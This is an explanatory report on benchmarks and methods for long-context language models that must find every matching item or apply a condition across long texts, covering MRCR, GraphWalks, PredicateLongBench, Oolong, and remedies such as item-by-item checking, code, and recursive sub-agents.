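AI companies now commonly report a different test, MRCR (Multi-Round Co-reference Resolution). Mai and Attia describe OpenAI's public version in *HELM Long Context*. The text is a long, artificial conversation in which a user repeatedly requests short pieces of writing, such as a formal letter about erasers or a riddle about cars. Some requests are identical. At the end, the model is given the number of one result, such as the sixth riddle about cars, and has to reproduce it with a random string of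 characters in front.

An answer without the string scores zero. Otherwise, a program compares the answer with the correct passage. The standard formula for this comparison is

Similarity = 2 × matching characters / total characters in both texts

An exact copy scores 1, and a wrong riddle still gets a little credit for any text it shares with the right one. The hardest common version has eight identical requests, so a model that returned one of the eight passages at random would score 12.5% plus some partial credit. Scores in the twenties are therefore not much better than guessing.

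In both MRCR and multi-matching retrieval, a model has to keep track of several items that match the same description, but in MRCR it returns only one of them. Suppose a model always overlooks one of the eight riddles, a different one each time. If it overlooks the third, it can still reproduce the first and second, but it will count the fourth as the third and be wrong about every later one too. Averaged over all positions, it would return the right riddle about 44% of the time. If it had to list all eight, it would score zero under the rule Yu and colleagues used.

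A score close to 100% is more informative, because a model has to distinguish nearly all of the eight passages and keep them in order to reach it. But that score doesn't show that the model would find 20 matches, or that it would stop looking once it had found them all.

### From guessing to near-perfect scores

Models from early 2025 did badly on this test even with fairly short texts. Mai and Attia tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and others on texts of up to 128,000 tokens. Palmyra X5, from the company Writer, scored highest at 0.256, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.214.

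By spring 2026, the leading models scored between about 26% and 76% on inputs of up to a million tokens. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a survey from March, lists 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6, 36.6% for GPT-5.4 and 26.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Vellum's *Everything You Need to Know About GPT-5.5*, which repeats OpenAI's launch figures, lists 74.0% for GPT-5.5 and 32.2% for Claude Opus 4.7.

Text length had a large effect. GPT-5.4 scored 97.3% on texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, 79.3% at 128,000 to 256,000, 57.5% at 256,000 to 512,000, and 36.6% in the longest group. All of these texts fit in its context window.

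But length can't explain why Opus 4.7 scored 59.2% at 256,000 tokens when its predecessor, Opus 4.6, scored 91.9%. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Opus 4.7 Part 2* that, as he understands it, Opus 4.6 reached its score with a very large reasoning budget, which Opus 4.7 doesn't support. If so, much of the difference in scores among the spring models reflects how much they could write before answering, and Opus 4.6 would also have scored lower for a user who wanted a quick reply.

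Scores also depend on how testers run the test and average the results. *Long Context Benchmarks* found three scores for GPT-5.2 with eight passages at around 256,000 tokens: 77.0%, 70.0% and 63.9%. The testers had used different reasoning settings and averaged over different groups of texts. A ten-point gap between two companies' tables may therefore come only from differences in testing.

Scores have since risen sharply. The newer figures below come from OpenAI and from Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3*, and all are for eight passages.

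| Model | 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 512,000 to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.5% | 36.6% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 66.3% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 98.5% | 98.1% |

OpenAI's best score on the longest texts rose from 36.6% to 96.3% in about six months. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, commented that OpenAI may have overcome a long-standing challenge. That seems right for MRCR itself, where the best models score 96% to 98%, leaving little room to separate them.

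These scores come from high reasoning settings. OpenAI reports the best result from any effort level. Meta ran Muse Spark 1.3 at its maximum setting and version 1.2 at "xhigh", so more reasoning may account for part of that 43-point improvement. An office user on a default setting could see lower accuracy.

OpenAI and Meta list no Claude or Gemini scores on these long texts. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) lists scores for both, but it uses Google's own version of MRCR and an average at 128,000 tokens. On that test, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 97.0%, GPT-5.6 Terra 93.5% and Claude Sonnet 5 81.5%. These were mid-priced models from August, so the results don't show how Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2 would do.

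### A closer test of complete lists

Another current test, GraphWalks, is closer to what Yu and colleagues measured. The model reads a long list of links, such as "A leads to B", between items with random-looking names. In the part called Parents, it has to return every item that leads directly to a given item, which is a form of multi-matching retrieval.

The usual score is F1, which combines precision (*P*), the share of returned items that are right, with recall (*R*), the share of right items that the model returned:

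F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

On texts of up to a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 71.1% on Parents, according to *Long Context Benchmarks*. Anthropic's later Mythos 5 scored 97.5%, according to Agentpedia, a guide that repeats figures from Anthropic's own report on the model. Mythos 5 scored only 79.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 68.1%, on a harder part of the test, in which the model has to follow links outward for several steps and return every item at a given distance. A model that misses an item at an early step can also miss everything reached through it, so the omissions grow from one step to the next.

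Mythos 5's 97.5% is the best sign so far that newer models can return nearly all the matches in a very long text. But F1 gives partial credit, and Yu and colleagues gave none. A model that found 19 of 20 matches and added nothing wrong would have an F1 of

2 × 1 × 0.95 / (1 + 0.95) ≈ 97.4%

A model could therefore score about as high as Mythos 5 even if it missed one item in every list of 20. In the invoice job, that would leave one supplier unpaid each time.

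## Why is it hard to apply a condition to every item in a long text?

A model can find a particular word by going straight to it. With a condition such as "above $2,000", the model has no word to match, so it has to judge every amount in the text. In 2024, GPT-4o could nearly always do this with four items and almost never with 1,000. By spring 2026, the best model could find one matching sequence among 26,000 random words, but it still failed most questions that required it to rule out the rest of the list.

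### One student with the right grade average

Yu and colleagues tested logic-based retrieval on the same kinds of number pairs and fictional students that they used for multiple matches. With the pairs, the model had to find the key whose value fell within a range. With the students, one question was who had a grade average between 2.25 and 2.58. If Hallie Turner has 4.96 and Sonali Jain has 2.52, the answer is Sonali Jain, but "2.52" appears nowhere in the question, so the model has to compare each average with both limits. A third set of questions used categories, such as which student is interested in a sport, when the text mentions only basketball.

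Exactly one item matched each time, so the models couldn't fail by leaving a list incomplete. They again answered without writing out their reasoning.

| Items in the text | GPT-4o, number pairs | GPT-4o, grade averages | GPT-4o, interests | Gemini 1.5 Flash, number pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 97% | 100% | 92% | 78% |
| 10 | 87% | 92% | 88% | 33% |
| 30 | not tested | not tested | 72% | not tested |
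| 100 | 38% | 30% | 42% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 5% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

The 100 pairs came to only about 1,000 tokens, and GPT-4o had no trouble finding a key from its exact value in much longer lists. It could also compare numbers, as its scores with four items show. It had trouble only when it had to make many comparisons at once.

GPT-4o still did much better than guessing, which would be right 1% of the time with 100 pairs. In one example, it had to find a value between 527 and 620 and chose 525. It may have found roughly the right values and then misjudged the lower limit, though one example is weak evidence.

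Yu and colleagues don't count a search for an exact number as logic-based, because a model can recognize identical numbers by their similarity. They also don't count a question that involves arithmetic but splits into separate lookups, such as "Whose age equals Lee's age minus Jack's?"

### Does the model calculate or look things up?

The researchers again used linear probes on Phi-3.5-mini, this time to compare three tasks:

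1. Find the key whose value is 5.
2. Find the key whose value is larger than 4 and smaller than 6.
3. Find the largest number in a list.

All the values were whole numbers, so the first two questions had the same answer. But the probes began to predict that answer at layer 14 for the first question and only at layer 19 for the second, the range question. They also began to predict the largest number at layer 19. The model also attended less to the correct pair for the range question than for the first.

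Yu and colleagues conclude that the range question is more like arithmetic than lookup. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of sequential steps before it writes something. If each comparison adds to those steps, a long enough list will need more of them than a single pass allows.

The probes are weak evidence for this, because two tasks can reach the same layer without using the same method. Phi-3.5-mini also did no better than guessing on range questions in the main test, where it chose the right pair out of ten only 9% of the time. The probing used easier numbers, but the results may still reflect a failed attempt more than a working method.

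Many search systems use embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. Yu and colleagues had two of these models search a set of 20 whole numbers. The models found an exact number 95–100% of the time, but found a number described as "greater than" or "less than" another only 16–37% of the time. Similarity is therefore a poor way to find a number in a range, though language models can use other methods.

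One of those methods can apply a condition to several items at once. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model a short list and asked it to find the fruit. They then copied the internal search signal from a small group of attention heads, the components that compute a model's attention, into a second run, where they asked for the vehicle in another list. In 86% of cases, the model named the fruit in the second list instead, which shows that the copied signal carried the condition "is a fruit" rather than the first list's answer.

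The same heads worked almost as well for professions (84%) but hardly at all for rhyming words (4%). Switching off 79 of them, fewer than 2% of the model's heads, cut its accuracy at choosing an item from 100% to 22.5%. Switching off the heads identified for counting matching items left its accuracy at that task near 90%, so counting must rely mostly on something else.

A model can test for some kinds of meaning in one pass, at least on a short list, so "every condition is arithmetic" is too strong. Sharma and colleagues used lists of about eight items, not 1,000, and didn't test number ranges. Their results suggest that conditions about meaning should be easier than conditions about spelling or sound, but GPT-4o's scores don't clearly show such a difference. With 100 students, it did somewhat better on interests than on grade averages, but with four students it did worse on interests.

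### Searching 26,000 random words

The 2024 tests gave models little room to reason. Jain and Velingker, two researchers at the chip company NVIDIA, gave newer models up to 16,000 tokens for their reasoning and answer in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH* (July 2026). Most tasks in their benchmark use a list of random strings of letters that is about 128,000 tokens long, and the model has to find five consecutive strings that meet a condition. Each task has 100 lists.

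In the simpler tasks, each condition applies to a single word. For example, the first word must start with "qa", the second must contain "tz", and so on for all five. In the harder tasks, the condition applies to neighboring pairs, because the five words must be in alphabetical order. Here is a small version with ordinary words:

*river, stone, apple, cloud, field, grass, tower, night, bread*

"River" and "stone" are in order, but "apple" comes before "stone" in the alphabet, so that run ends after two words. The words are in order again from "apple" through "tower", and then "night" breaks the run. The answer is *apple, cloud, field, grass, tower*.

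A child or a few lines of code could find five consecutive words in alphabetical order, but the full list has about 26,000 words. Five words can appear in 120 orders, so about 217 groups of five would be in alphabetical order by chance. The program that builds the lists breaks up all of these groups and leaves only the planted one.

The table shows the results for three models at high reasoning settings.

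| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five single-word conditions, find any match | 87% | 95% | 93% |
| The same, find all matches | 99% | 93% | 59% |
| The same, find all, with many partial matches | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| Five words in alphabetical order | 97% | 62% | 43% |
| Longest run in alphabetical order | 23% | 12% | 2% |
| Five in order, with eight scattered near-misses | 1% | 0% | 2% |
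| Five in order, with the near-misses clustered | 98% | 70% | 64% |
| Five in order within one of 20 lists | 1% | 2% | 10% |

Opus 4.6's score of 97% is much higher than the 2024 results. The model could write at most 16,000 tokens, which is less than one for each of the 26,000 words, so it must have ruled out most of the list without writing about it. A model therefore doesn't always need a written step for every item.

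### Ruling out the rest of the list

A model that has to find any match can stop at the first one, but to find all matches it has to make sure there are no others. Jain and Velingker tested this with lists that contained exactly one match, so the right answer was the same whether the model was asked for any match or all matches.

The paper reports that most models did much worse when asked to find all matches rather than any one match. The scores are more mixed. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 93% to 59%, but GPT-5.4 lost only two points, which could easily be chance. Opus 4.6 appeared to improve from 87% to 99%, but all its failures on the "any" question were refusals to answer. The paper's appendix also shows the words "any one" in the prompt for both questions. This is probably a printing mistake, but it leaves some doubt about what the models were asked to do.

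The alphabetical tasks are better evidence. The longest run in each list was always the planted run of five words, so the lists and answers were the same as in the basic task. Opus 4.6 still fell from 97% to 23% when asked for the longest run, and the other two models fell by at least 40 points. A model that is given the length can stop once it finds five words in order, but a model asked for the longest run has to keep track of the best one so far and check the rest of the list for a longer one. For the same reason, finding an invoice above $2,000 in the mailbox is easier than finding the largest invoice.

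### Items that almost match

Partial matches caused some of the biggest drops in score. In the basic single-word tasks, the list-building program removed all other words that met any of the five conditions, so the model could search for a word starting with "qa" and find the answer at once, much as in a needle test. Opus 4.6's score fell from 99% to 7% in the harder version, where a quarter of the other words met one of the conditions and the model had to find the only place where all five held in the right order.

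For the alphabetical task, Jain and Velingker planted eight near-misses. Each was a set of five words that would be in order if two swapped places, such as *apple, field, cloud, grass, tower*. When they scattered these through the random words, no model scored above 2%. When they clustered the same kind of near-misses around the answer, Opus 4.6 scored 98%.

The result with clustered near-misses suggests that models can tell a real match from a near-miss once they know where to look. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better with the cluster than with no near-misses, perhaps because a group of nearly sorted words stands out. Jain and Velingker suggest something similar.

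The collapse with scattered near-misses is harder to explain. Each near-miss sits between a word from later in the alphabet and one from earlier, making a block of seven words. Under the published recipe, one in 504 random blocks of seven has this pattern, so a list of 26,000 words should already contain about 50 by chance. Adding eight more should make little difference, but Opus 4.6's score fell from 97% to 1%. The planted sequences may differ from the random words in a way the researchers didn't notice.

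Near-misses also had much less effect in real documents. Jain and Velingker repeated the alphabetical tasks on the words of reports, novels and legal texts up to 365,000 tokens long. With scattered near-misses, Opus 4.6 fell from 61% to 49%, GPT-5.4 stayed at 36%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 6% to 11%. The researchers think ordinary words give a model more useful cues than random letters do. The 1% result is therefore a poor guide to how near-misses would affect office work.

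The task with 20 lists is easier to interpret. The five words had to come from a single list, but a sequence of five words in order also crossed each of the 19 boundaries between lists. A model that accepted the first sequence it found would be right about 5% of the time, and the three models scored between 1% and 10%. They may have found the sequences but overlooked the boundaries, or they may have run out of tokens.

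### More words in the same number of tokens

The number of items to check matters as well as the number of tokens, which companies usually use to describe a text's length. Jain and Velingker replaced a list of 26,000 random words with one of 60,000 shorter words that took up the same 128,000 tokens. GPT-5.4's score on the basic alphabetical task fell from 92% to 10%. It could write up to 128,000 tokens for both lists, so a tighter output limit can't explain the drop.

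The number of words alone probably can't explain it either. If every word added the same small risk of failure, 2.3 times as many words would lower the score only to about 83% (0.92^2.3). Shorter strings may also be harder to tell apart, and the researchers tested only one model. Still, a spreadsheet with thousands of short rows may be much harder to search than a report with the same number of tokens.

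### Running out of tokens and giving up

Jain and Velingker found that the main cause of these failures was reaching the output limit, so many of them don't show that a model was unable to judge the condition. GPT-5.4 scored 62% on the basic alphabetical task with a limit of 16,000 tokens and 92% with a limit of 128,000.

The way the test applied the limit also put GPT-5.4 at a disadvantage. The test gave Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a reasoning budget of 12,000 tokens, which left room for an answer. It let GPT-5.4 write up to 128,000 tokens but marked any response over 16,000 tokens as wrong. The gap between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in the table may therefore come partly from these settings.

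A larger token limit doesn't fully solve the problem. With one, GPT-5.4 improved a lot on the longest-run task but still scored well below its result on the basic one, and it barely improved with scattered near-misses. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a limit of 64,000 tokens on five questions where it had run out. It ran out again on some and, on the others, wrote 50,000 to 60,000 tokens and then refused to answer.

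When a model was wrong, it never gave even the first word of the right sequence. Jain and Velingker take this as a sign that the models failed to find the sequence, rather than finding it and copying it badly. But a response that reaches the limit may contain no answer, so the missing first word is weak evidence about those cases. Researchers can read the reasoning of open-weight models. Some of these models found the right place, became unsure and kept repeating the same line. Others copied out long sections of the list.

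*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) found the same two problems with more natural material. Its synthetic tasks combine many short texts, such as text messages, and a typical question is how many are spam. The model has to classify each message and then count. When the combined texts grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 90.9% to 62.4% and GPT-5's fell from 85.6% to 46.4%. These scores include partial credit for counts that are nearly right.

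At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro used up its output limit and returned nothing on 45% of questions. GPT-5.2 failed differently, attempting only 32% of questions, while the older GPT-5 attempted 83%. GPT-5.2 was right more often when it answered (52.8% against 44.5%), but it got only about 17% of all questions right, compared with 37% for GPT-5. GPT-5.2 had done very well on OpenAI's MRCR test, which measures how well a model picks out passages, but that score didn't predict whether it would attempt these questions.

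Bertsch and colleagues also tested whether judging each item was hard. They wrote the correct label beside every item, so the model no longer had to decide whether a message was spam. Scores for four models rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points. Most of the difficulty was in finding the relevant items and keeping count, which is close to the multi-matching problem. The researchers had removed confusing items, so judging would probably add more difficulty in a real mailbox, where a supplier's remark about payment can be ambiguous.

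### Do later models do better?

PredicateLongBench has no scores for models released since spring 2026, but a September test, *LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability. The model received about 120,000 tokens of documents describing 160 people and had to find everyone who met three to five conditions, such as working nights and enjoying fruit. A "fondness for watermelon" counted as enjoying fruit, but owning a watermelon-scented candle didn't. Exactly five people met all the conditions, and others met all but one.

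GPT-5.6 Sol named exactly the right five people 58% of the time when it read the documents directly. If it never added a wrong name and had an equal, independent chance of finding each person, it would have found each one about 90% of the time. Many of its wrong answers were therefore probably close to right. In the invoice job, the same 90% rate would mean missing about two of the 20 invoices.

Another of the tests supports the distinction between questions that split into steps and questions that don't. GPT-5.6 Sol had to follow a chain of eight calculations through 320 shuffled records, using each result to find the next record. It got 94% of these chains completely right. It scored 44% on two other tasks, which required finding every contradictory memo and every pair of matching programs. The tasks differ in other ways, but the pattern is the same as GPT-4o's in 2024.

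Newer models have these problems too. According to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (October 2026), frontier models still score below the maximum on Oolong's synthetic tasks. Pham and colleagues didn't test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Astra would probably do better than GPT-5.6 Sol, since it scored much higher on MRCR, but MRCR doesn't measure how well a model can check 160 people against a condition.

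## Do longer reasoning, code or splitting the text solve the problem?

Longer reasoning, code and splitting the text solve the problem for some texts. When GPT-4o checked 100 short résumés one at a time in writing and kept a running list of matches, it named all ten matching students 90% of the time, up from 0%. Code is even more accurate, but only on text with fields that a program can read. For long collections of ordinary messages, splitting the text among many model calls has raised accuracy the most so far, but many errors remain.

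### Checking every item in writing

The low scores from 2024 came from models that answered at once, in about 12 tokens. Yu and colleagues also tried four different prompts on GPT-4o, using 100 number pairs or 100 students each time:

1. Answer the question.
2. Think step by step, but don't check each item one by one.
3. Go through every item and write whether it meets the condition.
4. Do the same, and after each match, add the item to a list and write out the list so far.

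| Prompt | Number in a range | Grade average in a range | All 20 matching keys | All 10 matching students | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 38% | 30% | 50% | 0% | 12 |
| Step by step | 47% | 37% | 52% | 10% | 340 |
| Check every item | 100% | 100% | 90% | 20% | 1,500 |
| Check every item and keep a list | 100% | 100% | 92% | 90% | 1,700 |

The ordinary step-by-step prompt barely helped, though it made GPT-4o write 28 times as much. GPT-4o usually took only three or four general steps. The prompt also told it not to check each item, so the result doesn't show what GPT-4o would have done if it could choose its own steps.

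With the third prompt, GPT-4o answered every question about a condition correctly. It had previously chosen 525 when asked for a value in the range 527 to 620. This time it wrote "no" beside the first 50 values and "yes" beside 572.

This was not enough for listing ten students. GPT-4o had to collect the names from 1,500 tokens of its own notes, which is another multi-matching task, and it succeeded only 20% of the time. The running list raised the success rate to 90%, probably because the final list was already the answer. With number pairs, the list made almost no difference, even though there were 20 matches, and the paper doesn't explain why.

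Yu and colleagues also calculate how many steps the fourth prompt requires. Checking *N* items takes *N* steps. After the first match, the model writes a list of one item, after the second a list of two, and after the last a list of *n*. Writing the lists takes 1 + 2 + … + *n* steps, which equals (n² + n)/2, so

Total steps = N + (n² + n)/2

For 100 students and 10 matches, this gives

100 + (100 + 10)/2 = 155

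The paper calls this the minimum number of steps, but the experiment shows only that it is enough. It tested one model on lists of one length, and tried nothing between a few general steps and a check of every item. On the 20-key lists, GPT-4o did almost as well with 100 checks as with the formula's 310 steps. A model could also add each name to the list without repeating the earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.6 later searched 26,000 random words without writing a step for each one.

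GPT-4o wrote 1,700 tokens for those 155 steps, or about 11 per step. For a mailbox of 3,000 messages with 20 unpaid invoices, the formula gives 3,210 steps, or about 35,000 tokens at the same rate. Current models can write that much, but the user would have to wait and pay for it.

### What happens to long reasoning on longer texts

Oolong, a test by Bertsch and colleagues in which models classify and count many short texts, is now the usual way to compare remedies. Its synthetic part draws on ten collections of short texts that are easy to classify one at a time. Every text has a date and a user number. The questions cover counts, the most common category, particular users, and how the mix of categories changed after a certain date. The combined texts range from 1,000 to 4 million tokens.

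An answer that names a category, date or user has to be exactly right. For a count, the score depends on the difference between the correct number *y* and the model's answer *ŷ*:

Score = 0.75^|y − ŷ|

A count that is off by one scores 0.75, and one that is off by two scores about 0.56. An answer of 190 when the correct count is 200 scores about 0.06.

On this test, GPT-5-nano, a small model, did better at high reasoning effort than at low effort on inputs of up to about 64,000 tokens, but the setting made little difference on longer ones. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that extra effort encourages the model to write out a label for every text in the input, which works only while it has room to do so.

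DeepSeek-R1 often seems to have reached its output limit before it finished. In a sample of 2,400 of its responses, 56.3% contained no answer and 75.7% stopped in the middle of a sentence. About a quarter included reasoning about whether the task was possible at all. The model scored below random guessing on Oolong's synthetic texts but did well on the benchmark's other part, which consists of transcripts from a Dungeons & Dragons show.

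Gemini 3 Pro was also wrong more often when it reasoned for longer about texts of the same length. Harder questions could lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes, so this doesn't show that the extra reasoning did harm.

### Writing a program

A model with a code tool doesn't need to read the whole text. It can solve the problem like this:

1. The harness saves the text as a file.
2. The model looks at a few lines to learn how the text is organized.
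3. It writes a short program that goes through every record and keeps those that meet the condition.
4. The computer runs the program and returns the matches.

For the number pairs, GPT-4o wrote a loop that printed the key whose value lay between 527 and 620. The same program would work on a million pairs. If the records are already in a database, the model can write a one-line query instead.

In *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models*, Song, Yin and colleagues (2026) report that two medium-sized open-weight models, Qwen 3.6 and Gemma 4, correctly answered all 1,200 questions based on Oolong's records by writing programs. The researchers had put the category and user of each text in separate fields, so the programs only had to count. Gemma wrote an average of 209 tokens per question and Qwen wrote 1,260.

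In the original Oolong questions, no field marks whether a message is spam, so a program has to rely on rules, such as treating every message with the word "prize" as spam. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer and Paul, 2026) describes this as the usual weakness of coding agents, which use a search pattern instead of reading each entry.

In the mailbox, a pattern that matches "$" followed by a number would miss "USD 2,300" and any amount inside a scanned attachment. The program would still run without an error and return a tidy list. Someone could catch the mistake by reading a sample of the messages the program left out.

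Searching for relevant passages first is less promising. Bertsch and colleagues gave GPT-5 a search tool and a code tool for the Dungeons & Dragons transcripts, with up to five steps per question. It scored about 16 points lower on single transcripts and about 18 points lower on pairs than when it read the transcripts directly. Counting how often a character cast a certain spell, for example, requires finding dozens of scattered lines, and a few searches can easily miss some.

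### Splitting the text among many calls

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, combined code with reading. A recursive language model is a harness in which a model writes programs that call a model on pieces of the text:

1. The harness stores the text as a variable in a Python session. It tells the main model how long the text is and how to access it, but doesn't show it the whole text.
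2. The main model writes code to look at a few passages.
3. It writes a loop that cuts the text into pieces and sends each one to another model with an instruction, such as "Label every message as spam or not spam."
4. The program saves the replies, and the main model writes more code to count or combine them.
5. The main model stores the result in a variable, and the harness returns it to the user.

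The researchers used GPT-5 as the main model and the cheaper GPT-5-mini to read the pieces. On 50 Oolong questions about texts of 131,000 tokens, this setup scored 56.0%, compared with 44.0% when GPT-5 read the text directly. The average cost per question rose from $0.14 to $0.43. With so few questions, chance could explain part of the 12-point gain.

The improvement was much larger on Oolong-Pairs, a harder version with 20 questions about pairs of entries. GPT-5 scored 0.1% when it read the text directly and 58.0% as a recursive model, at about twice the cost. When the calls could start further calls, up to three levels deep, the score reached 76.0%.

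Both parts of the method, code and calls to another model, matter on Oolong. With code but without the calls, GPT-5 scored only 36.0%, less than when it read the text directly. The researchers saw Qwen3-Coder, another model they tested, use keyword rules instead when it couldn't make these calls.

The cost is hard to predict. A typical run cost less than giving GPT-5 the whole text, but a few runs in which the model struggled to find an answer raised the average. Qwen3-Coder made thousands of calls for simple tasks until the researchers added a warning to its prompt. It also often wrote faulty code, and adding a second level of calls lowered its Oolong score from 48.0% to 26.0% as those errors spread. The process was slow because the calls ran one after another, though a better implementation could run them at the same time.

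Lumer and Paul gave each piece to a full agent with its own files, search and code. For one of the Oolong texts, a program that starts one agent per entry would start 1,772 agents. The comparison covers 199 questions with texts of up to 4 million tokens. The scores for the first three methods come from an earlier study.

| Method | Model | Oolong score |
|---|---|---|
| Model receives the full text | GPT-5 | 59.2% |
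| Recursive language model | GPT-5 | 64.4% |
| Coding agent (Codex) | GPT-5 | 71.8% |
| Sub-agents with their own tools | GPT-5 | 81.4% |
| Sub-agents with their own tools | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.8% |

The ten-point lead over Codex is probably real, since its 95% interval runs from 4 to 15 points. The comparison with recursive language models is less clear because, according to Lumer and Paul, they couldn't run code in this test, although running code is central to their original design.

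Splitting the text also didn't remove the effect of length. With GPT-5, the sub-agents scored above 86% on texts of up to 64,000 tokens but between 53% and 80% on texts of 131,000 tokens or more. Each length has only about 15 questions, so these figures are rough. The paper doesn't report what the runs cost.

### Training a model to split its work

Models that can split a text don't always do so sensibly. *Trained Agentic Context Management* gave several models just two tools, one to read a given range of the text and one to start a fresh copy of the model with its own instruction. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 sometimes tried to read everything themselves or passed the original question to a copy unchanged. Claude Opus 4.6 split the text better, but it started so many copies that 100 questions cost more than $300, and its counts were still too high.

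The paper then trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on examples of good splitting. Each copy of the model could hold at most 8,000 tokens. For tasks where order doesn't matter, each copy divides its range in half and passes the halves to other copies, until the pieces are small enough to read. The answers are then added up in the reverse order of the splits. Where order matters, one copy reads the first piece, updates a running result, and passes it to the next copy with the rest of the text. Each copy handles the items that begin in its range and reads 200 more tokens at a time until the last item is complete, so that an item that crosses a boundary isn't lost or counted twice.

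| Length of text in tokens | GPT-5.4, reading everything | Small trained model, splitting the text |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 71.8% | 60.6% |
| 40,000 | 60.0% | 53.5% |
| 80,000 | 53.9% | 56.1% |
| 160,000 | 55.6% | 46.4% |
| 320,000 | 47.9% | 47.0% |

These scores are from Oolong's synthetic part, with 30 questions at each length. The paper concludes that the small model matches GPT-5.4 on texts longer than 40,000 tokens, which is roughly right except for a nine-point gap at 160,000. The result is impressive for a model with such a small window, but both models got less than half the credit on the longest texts. The paper doesn't measure cost, but it notes that the small model's computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, while that of standard attention grows with the square of the length.

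*Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) suggests that such training can carry over to longer texts. The researchers trained a model as a recursive language model on short tasks only, and its scores held up well on texts 2 to 64 times as long. Code alone was enough for MRCR and GraphWalks, where a program can find the repeated requests or follow the links. For Oolong, the model also had to send pieces of the text to other model calls.

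### Links between the pieces

Splitting works best when each piece makes sense by itself. In the mailbox, one call might read an invoice and another its payment confirmation. If each call lists the unpaid invoices in its own piece, the first will list an invoice the customer has already paid.

A safer plan is to have each call record facts, including every supplier, invoice number, amount, payment and credit note, instead of drawing conclusions. A program could then match these facts across the whole mailbox. This also avoids comparing every message with every other one, about 4.5 million pairs for 3,000 messages. It still depends on the calls recording each fact correctly, and on suppliers giving an invoice number when they confirm a payment.

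Calls can also leave out information that matters only when their results are combined. When the small trained model had to find the most common words in a text, its score fell from 100% at 10,000 tokens to 18% at 320,000, because the copies passed on incomplete counts. If each copy reported only the ten most common words in its piece, for example, a word that ranked eleventh in every piece would never appear in a report, even if it were among the ten most common overall. The same model scored 100% at every length on tasks that involved finding a single fact hidden in the text.

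### Keeping a running estimate

Song and colleagues avoid both long reasoning and generated code by keeping a small summary that changes as the records go by. It estimates how many different users, suppliers or other identities have appeared, using an established method called HyperLogLog:

1. A fixed formula turns each identity into a random-looking string of 64 zeros and ones. The same identity always gives the same string.
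2. The first part of the string selects one of 2,048 counters.
3. The program counts the zeros at the start of the remaining part and adds one. If the result is higher than the number in the counter, it replaces it.
4. At the end, a formula estimates the number of different identities from all the counters.

Long runs of zeros are rare, so high counter values mean that many different identities have appeared. Repeated identities don't change the counters. To combine summaries of two parts of a text, the program keeps the higher value for each counter, which gives exactly the same result as processing the text in one go.

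The summary always takes up 2 kilobytes. In a test with a million records, its average error was 1.6%. On the 1,200 questions that Gemma and Qwen had answered perfectly with code, Gemma scored 99.3% with the summary and Qwen 91.1%. Each model wrote only about two tokens per question.

This saving is large, but the task was narrow. Each question had two possible answers, such as whether more than 100 users had reported an error, so a small error in the estimate often didn't change the answer. The summaries also started from records already in separate fields, and Song and colleagues didn't test whether a model could extract such records from ordinary prose.

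The method also doesn't help with listing invoices, because the summary doesn't store the identities. It could estimate how many suppliers had sent an invoice, but not name them. For fewer than about 140 identities, an exact list takes up less space than the summary.

### What agents already do

Most popular coding agents can run code, save a long text as a file and start sub-agents. Lumer and Paul describe Anthropic's dynamic workflows, in which an agent can write a script that starts many sub-agents, much as in their own method. Reasoning models also write out steps without a special prompt. The running estimate is still a research method.

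When a context window fills up, these agents instead automatically shorten the earlier context, usually by summarizing it, and carry on. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) examines OpenAI's Codex and reports that Claude Code, Gemini CLI and most other popular agents use the same basic loop. A summary of 1,000 messages may leave out the one invoice that a later message refers to.

In the tests of recursive language models, an agent that summarized as it went scored 46.0% on Oolong, about the same as GPT-5 reading the text directly, and 0.1% on Oolong-Pairs. A much smaller model wrote the summaries, so the agent might do better with a stronger model writing them.

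An agent with the right tools may still use them poorly. Zhang and colleagues found that examples of how to divide a text improved GPT-5's Oolong results, even when the examples came from an unrelated task. Someone searching a mailbox can therefore probably get a more complete list by telling the agent to read every message in small batches, record each invoice and payment in a table, and use code only to match them.

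## How well do models reason over real long documents?

Models answer most questions about a real document correctly, even when it is around 100,000 tokens long. The failures seen on synthetic lists also occur in real texts, but they are usually milder. A longer text or more scattered evidence typically lowers scores by only one or two percentage points. Models have much more trouble when they must count things across many papers or decide which of a dozen written rules apply to a case.

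### Scope, dispersion and depth

In *Beyond Context Length*, Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026) investigated why some questions are harder than others when the texts are equally long. They built a benchmark called LURCH, which has 6,550 questions from 17 existing sources and texts with a median length of 103,000 tokens. The three largest sources supply 71% of the questions and use financial reports, Wikipedia articles and research papers. The texts in the other 14 include novels, chat histories and computer code.

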